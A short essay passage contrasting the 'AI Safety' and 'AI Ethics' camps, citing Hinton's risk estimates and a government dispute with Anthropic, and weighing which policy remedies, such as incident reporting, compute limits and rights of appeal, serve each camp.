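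People who worry about catastrophe often worry about present harms too. In the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Simon Coghlan and Shaanan Cohney call the two camps that split over the 2023 pause letter "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics", and argue for taking both seriously. They quote Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, but lists criminals, other bad actors and lost jobs as dangers before he mentions a takeover by AI. They place Anthropic in the safety camp, and note that the American government designated it a "supply chain risk" after it tried to stop the Department of War from using its models for mass domestic surveillance, which most people would consider a present harm.

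The two camps can also share remedies. If a law required companies to report when their systems took part in a break-in, police would have the numbers that the FBI lacks, and researchers would learn early whether agents were becoming harder to control. Other remedies serve only one camp. A limit on the computing power used in training is meant to contain dangerous models, and it would not help someone whom a simple program has refused a loan. A right to appeal could help that person, so legislators who care about both problems would have to pass both measures.
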